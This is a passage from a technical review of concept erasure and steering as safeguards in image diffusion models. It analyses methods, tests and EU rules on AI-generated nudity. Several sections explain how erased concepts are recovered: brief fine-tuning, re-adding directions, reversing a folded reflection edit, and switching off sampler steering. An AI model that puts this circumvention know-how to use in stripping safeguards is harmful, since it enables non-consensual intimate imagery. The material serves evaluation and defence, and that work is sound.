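He, Li and colleagues found such leakage in all four image encoders they tested, using 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities. In chest X-rays, they erased information about whether a chest tube was present, which is strongly associated with the diagnosis. An attack that tried to detect the tube from the erased vectors did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, so a test over the whole population would have missed the leakage. The tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

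Their variant of LEACE removes the mean differences within each group instead. It recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that was lost with LEACE, and leakage within groups was about the same. For image generators, CASteer's matched prompts serve a similar purpose. They balance the attributes that the prompts mention, but not necessarily those that the model adds to the pictures.

### Hiding a concept from non-linear predictors

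A stronger goal is to make the activations statistically independent of the concept, so that no predictor, linear or non-linear, can beat a constant guess. Some earlier methods map the activations to non-linear features and erase the concept linearly there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that a predictor that is non-linear in those features can still recover the concept.

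The Obliviator method minimises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances between non-linear functions of the activations and non-linear functions of the label. In the four-point example, neither coordinate covaries with the label, but their product $x_1x_2$ does, so HSIC is positive. With a suitable choice of functions, HSIC is zero only if the activations and the label are independent.

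Minimising HSIC alone could destroy all the other information in the activations, so Obliviator also rewards dependence on the original activations and, where available, on the labels of a task to preserve. These goals conflict and the problem has no closed-form solution, so Obliviator alternates between training an encoder to reduce dependence on the concept and rearranging the features to make the information to preserve easier to detect. Measuring task accuracy after each round shows how much accuracy is lost with each further reduction. In tests on language models, Akbari and colleagues found that erasure reduced task accuracy less in more capable models, which they attribute to better separation of concepts.

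In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder that turns an activation $x$ into an erased version $e(x)$, and a decoder that reconstructs $x$ from $e(x)$ and the concept's value $c$. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between $e(x)$ and $c$. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and $e(x)$ is independent of $c$, then $e(x)$ retains as much information about $x$ as any version independent of $c$ can. That maximum is $H(x\mid c)$, the information in $x$ that remains when $c$ is known.

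For the four points, $x$ contains two bits and $H(x\mid c)$ is one bit. Keeping only the first coordinate achieves this limit, since that coordinate is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whether or not the concept is present. Complete erasure therefore removes half the information here. Linear guardedness removed none, but a non-linear predictor could still recover the concept fully.

The proof assumes that everything worth preserving is independent of the concept. Nudity violates this assumption because every nude picture contains a person. If an activation still reveals after erasure that the picture is an empty landscape, it also reveals that there is no nudity. Making activations independent of nudity over all prompts would therefore require removing information about whether the picture contains a person, so independence within pictures of people is a more reasonable goal.

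The theorem also describes an ideal result that training may not reach, because, as Simai and colleagues note, their procedure uses finite samples and a non-convex loss. In a simulation, small violations of the independence assumption made erasure only slightly worse. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no tractable method can defeat every non-linear predictor without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data are generated. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form.

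An image generator also needs activations in the format that its next layer takes as input. The decoder could produce them if $c$ were always set to "absent". If $e(x)$ were independent of the concept, the decoder's output would be too. Simai and colleagues use the decoder this way to change concepts in language-model representations. In an image generator, such an edit would still change the activations at only one layer.

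### What Double Projections proves

*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* contains several theorems about erasure in image generators, but they concern only a weight matrix and a list of embeddings. The method, DP, projects a target embedding $c$ onto a subspace of safe concepts to obtain a replacement $c_*$. It then edits a weight matrix $W$ so that $c$ produces the output that $c_*$ produced before the edit.

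Unlike UCE, DP allows only changes that leave the outputs for all listed retained embeddings exactly as they were. If $c_\perp$ is the part of $c$ orthogonal to all of those embeddings, the smallest such change is

$$\Delta W=\frac{W(c_*-c)\,c_\perp^{\top}}{\|c_\perp\|^2}$$

A retained embedding has a dot product of zero with $c_\perp$, so its output stays the same. The target's output changes by exactly $W(c_*-c)$, as intended, provided $c_\perp$ is non-zero. In the earlier example, Snoopy's embedding is the sum of those for "dog" and "cartoon", so $c_\perp$ is zero and DP can't change Snoopy's output.

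If $c_\perp$ is small, the guarantee still holds, but DP can distort unlisted concepts. Suppose "dog" is $(1,0,0)$, "cartoon" is $(0,1,0)$, Snoopy is $(1,1,0.1)$ and $W$ is the identity matrix. DP maps Snoopy exactly to "dog" and leaves both retained concepts unchanged. But it maps Mickey, an unlisted concept at $(0,1,0.1)$, to $(0,0,0)$, because it has to amplify the small third coordinate to move Snoopy all the way to "dog".

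Another theorem explains the damage from UCE. When UCE moves the target's output, it also moves a retained embedding's output by at least a certain fraction of that distance, and this minimum fraction grows with the overlap between the two embeddings. In the earlier UCE example, the output for "dog" moved half as far as the output for Snoopy. When the list of retained concepts is long, DP can protect only the main directions of their subspace, so the preservation is approximate, with an error that the paper bounds.

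When DP erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, a classifier recognised the erased object in 0.8% of images on average, down from 85.9%. Accuracy on the other nine objects fell by 2.4 percentage points. With UCE, the classifier still recognised the erased object in 7.8% of images, and accuracy on the other objects fell by 6.7 points. DP doesn't preserve the other objects perfectly because the theorem covers fixed embeddings, while the text encoder's output for a word also depends on the word's position and the rest of the prompt.

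On FLUX, DP edits the embedding layer, before position and context have an effect. Recognition of the erased objects fell from 90.6% to 1.0%, and accuracy on the others fell by only 0.6 points. UCE left 23.9% and cost 2.2 points. (The paper's text gives 23.9% as the cost to other objects, but its table shows that this is the figure for the erased ones.)

The paper counts a target as erased if, for every prompt that asks for it, the probability of generating it is at most some small $\delta$. It then replaces this goal with the matrix problem, because optimising the probability directly is infeasible. None of its theorems connects the edited matrix to that probability, so the low recognition rates are only experimental results for the prompts tested.

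## Tests of whether the concept is gone

The theorems about edited weight matrices don't establish what the model can still draw, so researchers have to test it. The usual test is to prompt the edited model with the concept's name and look at the picture. A picture without the concept is weak evidence of removal, because a diffusion model produces a coherent picture even for a meaningless string such as "asdf hjasfk". If an edit only broke the link between the word "church" and churches, the model would treat "church" much like that string, but the rest of the network might still be able to draw churches.

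Suppression and removal should give different results when a test changes something other than the concept's name. A suppressed concept can come back with little help, while a removed one should appear no more often than it would in a model that had never learned it. The amount of help matters because, if a few example pictures bring a concept back, the model may have relearned it from them.

### Blocked guidance or lowered likelihood

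Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, propose two models of what an erasure method does. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with the way the prompt guides the picture. In destruction-based removal, it makes the concept less likely even without a prompt. Bayes' rule separates the two effects:

$$\nabla_z\log p(z\mid c)=\nabla_z\log p(z)+\nabla_z\log p(c\mid z)$$

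The left side is the score for a noisy latent $z$ under the prompt $c$. The first term on the right pulls the latent towards pictures that are likely in general, and the second pulls it towards pictures that match the prompt. Avoidance changes the second term, while destruction changes the first.

If the original model draws a church in one of every 1,000 pictures without a prompt, an edit that completely blocks the word "church" and changes nothing else will leave that rate the same. A test of 100 unprompted pictures would show no churches about 90% of the time. But if the latent already contained a partly formed church, the model's unchanged prediction without a prompt could complete it.

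### Unfinished and partly hidden pictures

Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods in Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten objects and three painters' styles. The original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model ran the rest. UCE and RECE are linear edits that solve for new cross-attention weights, and RECE repeats the edit for embeddings that still produce the concept. Task-vector erasure subtracts a direction in the weights found by fine-tuning. The other four methods fine-tune the model to erase the concept. Among these, ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, ESD-u trains other parts of the U-Net, and gradient ascent directly lowers the concept's likelihood.

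Each figure is the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept. The last column covers unrelated concepts, so higher is better there.

| Method | Normal prompt | Finished after 5 steps | Finished after 10 steps | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
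| ESD-x | 3.6 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods appear to remove the concept when tested with a normal prompt. But when the original model began a picture and the UCE model finished it, the concept appeared about ten times as often as with a normal prompt. In one example, the original model ran only the first five steps, and Van Gogh's style still returned in the finished picture.

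This result is evidence against the fourth premise of the argument for erasure by direction, that no other layer or input supplies the concept. UCE changes how cross-attention responds to the words "Van Gogh", but the partly denoised latent already contains some of the style, and the rest of the network can continue it. The result doesn't test the third premise, that nothing else in the edited layer carries the concept, because the style could have returned through the latent even if the edit had removed every trace of Van Gogh from the keys and values.

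The original model started each picture, so 42.7% overstates what the UCE model can draw alone. A model that had never seen a garbage truck might also turn a truck-shaped blur into an image classified as a garbage truck. The low rates for gradient ascent and task vectors show that a partly formed picture isn't enough for every model. These two methods also damaged unrelated concepts more, but general damage can hardly explain a rate of 1.1% when the same models still drew unrelated concepts 52.2% of the time. A model trained without the concept would be a better control.

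In a second test, Lu and colleagues hid part of a picture of the concept and had the edited model fill the gap. The classifier recognised the concept in 69.1% of the results for UCE and 61.7% for gradient ascent, compared with 77.7% for the original model. These figures are of little use for judging erasure because the classifier saw the whole picture, including the part that the model hadn't drawn. CLIP similarity inside the gap, a more informative measure, was 26.9 for UCE, 26.3 for RECE, 25.9 for task vectors and 22.7 for STEREO, compared with about 29 for the original. The task-vector model also filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*, although it did well with unfinished pictures. Like the previous test, this one is relevant to the fourth premise, because the visible part of the picture is another source of the concept.

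Adding random noise during sampling gives the model no information about the concept, so if the concept returns, that is stronger evidence that the model can still draw it. The concept returned in 21.9% of cases for UCE and 30.7% for ESD-x, but Lu and colleagues made several attempts and kept the picture that CLIP rated closest to the concept, which raises the rate. Ordinary samplers that add noise already gave 17% to 18% for UCE, so the extra noise made only a small difference. A test with a deterministic sampler alone could therefore miss a concept that the same weights produce fairly often with another standard sampler. This also bears on the fourth premise, since the edit had not blocked every way of producing the concept.

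According to Lu and colleagues, the published version adds a test in which a separate classifier steers the latent towards the concept. This revealed traces of the concept in some models that had passed other tests, but the classifier itself supplies information about the concept. Searches for unusual inputs have also recovered erased concepts from many edited models.

Lu and colleagues increased the strength of ESD-x, ESD-u, gradient ascent and task-vector erasure and observed what replaced the concept. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the images gradually shifted towards one consistent alternative, while the two versions of ESD switched more abruptly to varied images. They interpret the first pattern as destruction of the concept and the second as avoidance, but acknowledge that avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement. The test covered only methods that involve fine-tuning,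 so it doesn't show whether a linear edit removed its target.

Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods work by avoidance. The table supports this for UCE, RECE and ESD, but not every method fits one of the two categories. STEREO, for example, resisted extra noise but not a picture begun ten steps earlier. The last column is relevant to the fifth premise, that other concepts don't depend on what the edit removes. The methods that best prevented the concept's return also did the most damage to unrelated concepts.

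### Reversing an edit by retraining

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tested whether brief fine-tuning could bring back concepts that UCE or ESD had erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4. One fine-tuning method reverses ESD's training objective, moving the model's noise estimate towards the concept. The other, DreamBooth, teaches a model to associate a rare word with a few example pictures.

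The table gives a classifier's average accuracy on ten objects, which was 74.9% for the unmodified model.

| Edited model | Before retraining | Reversed ESD training | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |
| ESD | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |

(The paper's text gives 59.0%, but the individual results average 48.8%.) Recovery varied a lot between objects. Reversing ESD's training on the UCE model restored French horns to 99.3% but tench, a kind of fish, only to 4.5%. UCE hadn't erased golf balls well. The classifier recognised them in 68.5% of pictures before retraining, and DreamBooth reduced this to 15%.

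Reversing ESD's training brought the CLIP scores for five painters' styles back to about their original level or higher. The DreamBooth scores are harder to believe. After ESD, the score for Caravaggio rose to 0.971, compared with 0.226 in the original model. CLIP similarity between a picture and a text is normally far lower than 0.971, so these scores may not be comparable.

Liu and Zhang timed both procedures on one object, the cassette player, and each took less than seven minutes on one graphics card. They conclude that the concepts had remained dormant in the model. Their experiment shows that the edits can be reversed quickly, but it doesn't establish that the concepts were dormant. DreamBooth teaches models new things from a few pictures, so it should also work on a model that has truly lost a concept. The other procedure may teach the concept too, because in the paper's notation its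 training target comes from the original model's noise estimates, although the discussion says the procedure uses signals within the erased model.

A fair control would give the same training to a model that had never learned French horns. If the UCE model recovered them much faster, that would be evidence that the rest of its network still contained part of what is needed to draw them. This would bear on the fourth premise. Even then, the test couldn't show whether the removed direction held the whole concept, because the reverse training adjusts attention weights in the U-Net, including those that UCE changed, and may put the direction back.

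### Putting directions back

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, add directions to the edited model's activations without changing its weights. They apply their method, SAE-Audit, to six erasure methods and 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The method records the activations of the original and edited models on pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog in the same scene. A sparse autoencoder trained only on the original model's activations then breaks both models' activations into the same features.

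For each feature, let $\mu_N$ be the average difference between the paired prompts in the original model, $\sigma_N$ the standard deviation of that difference, and $\mu_E$ the average difference in the edited model. The audit ranks features by

$$V=\frac{|\mu_N|}{\sigma_N}\,(1-R),\qquad R=\min\big(1,\max(0,\mu_E/\mu_N)\big)$$

The score is high for features that responded strongly and consistently to the concept before the edit and much less afterwards. If $\mu_N=2$, $\sigma_N=0.5$ and $\mu_E=0.4$, then $R=0.2$ and $V=3.2$. (A tiny constant in the denominators prevents division by zero.)

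The audit takes the ten highest-ranked features in each of three blocks and combines their original differences into one vector per block. It then adds a multiple of each vector at every patch and denoising step. It chooses the multiple on validation scenes and tests it on other scenes. This is ordinary steering with a fixed vector, used here to restore the concept. As a control, Shi and colleagues randomly assign the same values to other features.

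Of the 78 combinations of concept and erasure method, 67 had enough suitable images to be tested. A combination counts as recovered if the detection rate with the chosen features is at least 20 percentage points higher than with the random control, and a paired statistical test also favours the chosen features. By this standard, 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity were recovered, but only 14 of the 39 involving styles, characters or logos were.

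Each cell below gives the detection rate with the chosen features, followed by the rate with random features. UCE and SPEED are linear edits, while both versions of ESD use fine-tuning.

| Concept | UCE | SPEED | ESD-x | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 76% / 0% | 72% / 3% | 74% / 0% | 10% / 0% |
| Fire hydrant | 92% / 4% | 100% / 9% | 69% / 0% | 18% / 0% |
| Nudity | 59% / 5% | 74% / 0% | 71% / 6% | 48% / 0% |
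| Spider-Man | 55% / 0% | not tested | 24% / 0% | 4% / 0% |
| Van Gogh | 15% / 0% | not tested | 12% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Monet | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

These rates are probably too high. Shi and colleagues ran the audit with two rules for choosing the blocks and, for each combination, reported the result from whichever rule did better on the test images. This gave 40 recoveries out of 67 combinations, while the rules used alone gave 22 and 37. Results on the test images also influenced parts of the design, and Shi and colleagues call the comparison exploratory. When they fixed the method in advance and generated new images for cats after UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none of 48 for random features. The difference is real but below their 20-point threshold.

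The detector can also mistake cat fur for a cat. In a separate sample of cats after UCE, three people judged 10 of 20 pictures to show both a cat and the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for the random control.

The audit is relevant to the second premise, that the direction causes the concept. In many of the edited models, the later layers still produce a cat when they receive a suitable direction. But that direction comes from the original model and can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so the audit doesn't show how much of the concept the edited model kept.

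In the earlier projection example, projecting $d=(0.6,0.8)$ out of $(5,0)$ gave $(3.2,-2.4)$. Adding back $3d=(1.8,2.4)$ restores $(5,0)$ whether or not $d$ held the whole concept. Testing the third premise requires leaving $d$ out and looking for the concept in what remains.

A failed recovery doesn't prove removal either. The chosen features rarely restored Van Gogh or Monet, but adding the mean difference between the paired activations brought back both painters' brushwork. Across all styles, the mean difference had a detection rate of 37%, compared with 24% for the chosen features at the same blocks. For objects, it did much worse than the chosen features (20% compared with 68%). Over all concepts, the weights of a linear probe had a detection rate of 5%, compared with 20% for the mean difference. The probe result is consistent with the earlier argument that a good direction for reading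 a concept can be a poor one for changing it.

The features that an edit weakens most also aren't necessarily the best for restoring the concept. In another test on cats after UCE, features chosen by SAeUron's method led to a detection in 21 of 48 images, compared with 8 of 48 for features chosen by the audit's ranking. The vectors had the same length, so the difference is more likely due to the choice of features than to the strength of the intervention.

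### Edits without these tests

The three studies leave large gaps, particularly for methods that project or steer during sampling.

| Edit | Unfinished or partly hidden picture | Retraining | Direction put back |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RECE | Yes | No | No |
| SPEED | No | No | Yes |
| Double Projections | No | No | One object |
| Task vector | Yes | No | No |
| ESD | Yes | Yes | Yes |
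| STEREO, gradient ascent | Yes | No | No |
| SAFREE, AdaVD, CASteer, SHIFT | No | No | No |

Double Projections was tested only once, in the only test on a diffusion transformer. After the method was used to erase English springer spaniels from FLUX.1-schnell, the detector still found one in 11 of 48 images with the chosen features and in 8 of 48 with random features. The difference of three images is too small to show that either set of features worked better.

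We learn little about steering from retraining, because steering leaves the original weights in place. The unfinished-picture test would be more useful. It is close to the SHIFT experiment in which steering only the last two of four steps did little to suppress Snoopy. Half the denoising was already complete when steering began, so this was a harder test than starting from the fifth of 50 steps.

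CASteer might do better because it measures the concept in each patch as the picture forms. But if Van Gogh's brushwork were already in the latent and the prompt described only a harbour, the dot product of the concept direction and the cross-attention output could be close to zero while self-attention continued the style. One could test this by starting a picture with a Van Gogh prompt, then switching to a harbour prompt and turning CASteer on after five steps.

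## Steering as a safeguard and who controls sampling

Steering works only if the sampler runs it. On a hosted service, the developer's computers run every denoising step, so users can't turn the steering off. When a developer releases the weights, users run the sampler on their own computers. The release may include steering code, but users can delete it, set the steering strength to zero or write a sampler without it.

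The same applies to prompt filters and image detectors. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's tests of image tools on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Seven of the top nine tools would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt, and only 3% of what must be a larger group of tools had any moderation. These numbers don't show whether the developers left safeguards out or someone removed them later.

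### Guidance away from unsafe text

Safe Latent Diffusion, from 2022, is an early example of steering code in the sampler. At each step, it moves the noise estimate away from the estimate for a text that describes unsafe content. Written with noise estimates instead of the scores used in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the formula is

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+s\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing)-\mu\,(\epsilon_n-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

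Here $\epsilon_c$, $\epsilon_n$ and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ are the network's estimates given the user's prompt, the unsafe text and the empty prompt. The first two terms are ordinary classifier-free guidance with strength $s$. The factor $\mu$, which varies with the user's prompt, sets how strongly the sampler steers away from the unsafe text.

Suppose the second coordinate of the noise estimate represents nudity. Let the prompt's difference $\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing$ be $(1,0.4)$ and the unsafe text's difference $\epsilon_n-\epsilon_\varnothing$ be $(0,1)$. With $s=7.5$, ordinary guidance adds $(7.5,3)$. Subtracting $\mu$ times the unsafe text's difference cancels the nudity component when $\mu=3$, but leaves 2 when $\mu=1$ and −2 when $\mu=5$. A prompt with a different nudity component needs a different $\mu$.

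A negative prompt is a special case of this formula. Putting the unsafe text in place of the empty prompt gives

$$\epsilon_n+s\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_n)=\epsilon_\varnothing+s\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing)-(s-1)(\epsilon_n-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

which fixes $\mu$ at $s-1$, or 6.5 in the example. Safe Latent Diffusion can set $\mu$ independently of $s$, but it needs three network estimates per step instead of two. Over 50 steps, that means 150 estimates instead of 100.

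### What a hosted service gains and what it pays

Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer can withdraw it as soon as they find that it spoils harmless pictures. Updates are also quick, since Safe Latent Diffusion needs only new text and SHIFT can build a new edit in minutes. The developer can also use different settings for different customers, such as a medical publisher and a drawing app for children.

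A hosted service can combine steering with other safeguards, as the InGuard system does. The service can also block accounts, which matters because users can keep trying. If a prompt gets past the steering 3% of the time and each attempt is independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one of 50 attempts will succeed. A benchmark that counts the share of unsafe images doesn't measure this cumulative risk.

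The extra computation varies widely by method. CASteer adds a dot product and a subtraction for each patch in each cross-attention layer, which is little compared with the layer's own matrix multiplications. Safe Latent Diffusion increases the number of network estimates by half, and STG can roughly triple the sampling time.

Errors may be the larger drawback. Suppose a service generates a million images a day, of which 1% would contain nudity without steering. If steering prevents 90% of these, 1,000 remain. If it also spoils 2% of the other images, that is 19,800 a day, or about two for every nude image it prevents. This ratio gets worse as the unwanted content gets rarer, even if the method's error rates stay the same. Steering only on prompts that a classifier flags as risky would reduce the damage, but would also miss any unsafe image from an innocent-looking prompt.

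A developer that controls the sampler may still use that control badly. *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, from the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists formal investigations by the European Commission, two British regulators and the Irish data protection authority. The investigations concern AI-generated sexualised images such as those from Grok, which X offers as a hosted service.

### Guidance on a model that has already been edited

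*Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* tests whether steering adds protection to a model whose weights have already been edited to remove a concept. The model is Stable Diffusion 1.4 after DUO, a method that fine-tunes it on pairs of safe and unsafe images. The experiments add either Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium setting or SAFREE, which projects parts of the prompt away from a list of unsafe phrases.

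The nudity test uses 95 adversarial Ring-A-Bell prompts, with NudeNet as the detector. The violence test uses 150 I2P prompts that very often produce inappropriate images, with Q16 as the detector. Each cell in the table gives the share of images classified as safe, followed by similarity to the unmodified model's images (1 minus LPIPS). Higher values are better for both.

| DUO editing | DUO alone | Safe Latent Diffusion, phrases | Safe Latent Diffusion, learned embedding | SAFREE, phrases | SAFREE, learned embedding |
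|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, strong | 93% (0.70) | 94% (0.68) | 98% (0.56) | 84% (0.65) | 97% (0.56) |
| Nudity, medium | 72% (0.77) | 72% (0.74) | 99% (0.63) | 68% (0.67) | 96% (0.59) |
| Nudity, weak | 44% (0.80) | 48% (0.78) | 94% (0.71) | 57% (0.68) | 95% (0.63) |
| Violence, strong | 75% (0.63) | 77% (0.64) | 81% (0.42) | 79% (0.60) | 93% (0.41) |
| Violence, medium | 61% (0.82) | 76% (0.78) | 88% (0.69) | 79% (0.73) | 95% (0.68) |
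| Violence, weak | 19% (0.92) | 58% (0.83) | 76% (0.79) | 57% (0.75) | 83% (0.71) |

With written phrases, guidance did little against nudity, and SAFREE made two of the three versions in the table worse. The paper attributes this to the edited model no longer responding to the phrases. The formula for Safe Latent Diffusion shows how this could happen. ESD, for example, trains the model to give nearly the same noise estimate for the unsafe text as for the empty prompt. If that shrinks $\epsilon_n-\epsilon_\varnothing$ from $(0,1)$ to $(0,0.1)$, then $\mu=3$ removes only 0.3 from the nudity component. An adversarial prompt may still produce nudity through an embedding that the edit didn't affect.

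This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. They measure the finished images, not the size of $\epsilon_n-\epsilon_\varnothing$, and DUO trains on images instead of matching the two estimates as ESD does. SAFREE compares embeddings from the text encoder and doesn't use $\epsilon_n$, so if the edit left the encoder unchanged, SAFREE would alter each prompt exactly as before. Its poor results would then need another explanation, perhaps that the prompts still producing the concept are far from the listed phrases.

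The paper's title also overstates the result. Guidance with phrases helped considerably against violence after weak or medium editing. The nudity prompts were adversarial, and Safe Latent Diffusion can do badly on such prompts even when the model hasn't been edited, as it did in tests by Li, Chen and colleagues. Running the same guidance on the unmodified model would show how much of the guidance's weakness comes from the editing.

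The proposed remedy uses the Concept Inversion attack as a defence. It learns an embedding from a set of harmful pictures, then uses it in place of the written phrases. For nudity, this took 77 images from the original model and about 15 minutes of learning. An embedding learned from one edited version of the model also worked on the others, so a developer might not need to repeat the process after every update. However, the developer needs a collection of harmful images, which is a serious obstacle when the material is illegal to possess.

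The learned embedding raised safety in every row, but it also changed the pictures more. For nudity, stronger editing alone worked about as well at a comparable similarity. It gave 93% safety at a similarity of 0.70, while weak editing plus Safe Latent Diffusion with the learned embedding gave 94% at 0.71. The advantage is clearer for violence, where the remedy reached 88% at 0.69, while the best result from DUO alone was 75% at 0.63.

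### Folding a projection into the weights

A developer who releases a model's weights can try to make steering permanent by building it into the weights. SAFER does this with its projection of the prompt embedding, and Gaintseva and colleagues show how to do it with CASteer in Stable Diffusion XL and SANA.

They describe the last operation in these models' cross-attention blocks as multiplication by a matrix $W$, with no bias and no activation function. If the input to this operation is $h$, the output is $c=Wh$. CASteer without clipping replaces $c$ with $(I-\beta ss^{\top})c$, where $s$ is the steering vector. Substituting for $c$ gives

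$$c'=(I-\beta ss^{\top})Wh=W'h,\qquad W'=W-\beta\,s\,(s^{\top}W)$$

The developer can calculate $W'$ once and save it in place of $W$. The new matrix has the same size, so the edited model runs as fast as the original. The change is a rank-one LoRA, the product of the column $-\beta s$ and the row $s^{\top}W$.

For example, with

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad s=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

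projection ($\beta=1$) replaces the first row of $W$ with zeros, so the layer can no longer output anything along $s$. Reflection ($\beta=2$) changes the first row to $(-2,0)$. Gaintseva and colleagues write the folded matrix for $\beta=1$, but the same algebra works for any fixed strength.

This works only under certain conditions:

- The same vector has to work at every denoising step, because the weights don't change between steps. For Stable Diffusion XL and SANA, Gaintseva and colleagues take one vector per layer from a distilled version of the model that draws a picture in a single step. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, they used a separate vector for each step, so CASteer's strong nudity results there don't describe a folded model.
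- The steered output has to come directly from a linear layer. A bias $b$ would be no obstacle, since the developer could replace it with $(I-\beta ss^{\top})b$. A non-linear function between $W$ and the steering would be one.
- There can be no clipping, because it makes the edit nonlinear. A matrix that reflects $(3,4)$ to $(-3,4)$ must also map $(-3,-4)$ to $(3,-4)$, but clipped CASteer leaves $(-3,-4)$ unchanged.

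When these conditions hold, folding changes where the calculation happens but not its result, apart from rounding. CASteer's unclipped results for Stable Diffusion XL and SANA should therefore also apply to a folded file. Giving up clipping worsens the results only slightly in Stable Diffusion XL at the default strength, but more in SANA.

### Undoing a folded edit

Folding changes the file that people download, so deleting a line of sampling code no longer restores the concept. But it doesn't affect copies of the original weights that people already have, such as those of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Folding can do more for a new model if the developer never releases the unedited version.

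Even then, reflection would be easy to reverse. Anyone who knows $s$ can multiply $W'$ by $I-2ss^{\top}$ to reflect again and recover $W$ exactly. A user who doesn't know $s$ may be able to calculate it with CASteer's procedure. In the first edited layer of a one-step model, the same prompt pairs and starting noise would now give $-s$, which defines the same reflection as $s$. The user could restore that layer and then move on to the next.

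Projection is harder to reverse, because it removes the row $s^{\top}W$ from the file. In a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix, that row is 1,280 of about 1.6 million numbers. A user can still find $s$ from the edited matrix, since it is a direction in which the layer can't produce any output, but would have to relearn the missing row by fine-tuning on pictures of the concept.

None of the retraining tests in the previous section used a folded CASteer model, but Liu and Zhang's brief fine-tuning restored many of the objects that UCE, another edit to the cross-attention weights, had erased. Only one person would need to do the fine-tuning, and they could then share the repaired weights or a small LoRA with others.

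Folding the edit into the model file is still better than optional code for people who aren't trying to get around it. Someone who builds an app on the edited file gets the safeguard without installing anything, and a user who types an ambiguous prompt is less likely to get a nude image by accident. Users can remove the edit even if a licence forbids it.

### What the EU ban asks of those who release weights

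The EU began banning AI-generated intimate imagery made without consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, as The Brussels Times reports in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

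The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans providers from putting a system that could produce such material on the market in only two cases. In the first, producing the material is the system's intended purpose. In the second, the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These safeguards must reliably prevent the outcome, account for foreseeable misuse and correct observed or reported misuse.

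Open-source releases aren't exempt, but the regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, recognise that providers have different degrees of control. A provider that keeps effective control, for example through a web interface, may have to follow up and report misuse. Any provider should take corrective measures when users get around a safeguard, but which measures are reasonable depends on how the provider distributes the system. A developer can't add a new steering vector to copies people have already downloaded, so the safeguards present at release matter more for downloadable weights.

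The recitals list measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and classifying outputs. The list doesn't name steering, but it is open-ended. A measure is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents the material or makes it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around it without significant technical modification.

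By that standard, steering code that a user can switch off with a setting would probably be inadequate on its own for released weights. A folded projection is easier to defend as adequate, since undoing it requires fine-tuning. But if users can easily download the unedited weights or a ready-made LoRA, a regulator might reasonably say that bypassing the edit takes no significant modification. The ban applies to AI systems, which the AI Act distinguishes from the models they are built on, so it may also matter whether a developer releases only a weights file or a complete program. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban, with comments open until 8 January 2027.

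The ban applies to people and organisations that use a system only if they use it to make the prohibited material. It covers anyone who removes a safeguard from a lawful model for that purpose. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission sent its first requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking about "nudification" apps on their services. App stores and search engines can limit access to such apps even when the model's developer no longer controls the weights.

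The legal category also differs from the concept of nudity that the erasure methods target. For intimate imagery, the European Union bans only realistic depictions of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It allows nudes of people who don't exist and medical images made with consent. Consent isn't visible in a picture, so no direction in the model's activations can separate a permitted nude from a prohibited one. A developer could suppress all realistic nudity, which would also block lawful uses, or check consent outside the model, which only works while the developer controls access to the model.

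The nudity tests described in earlier sections start from text prompts, but a nudification app starts from a photograph of a real person. A better test of steering as a safeguard against such apps would give the steered model photographs of consenting adults, ask it to undress them, and count how often it did.
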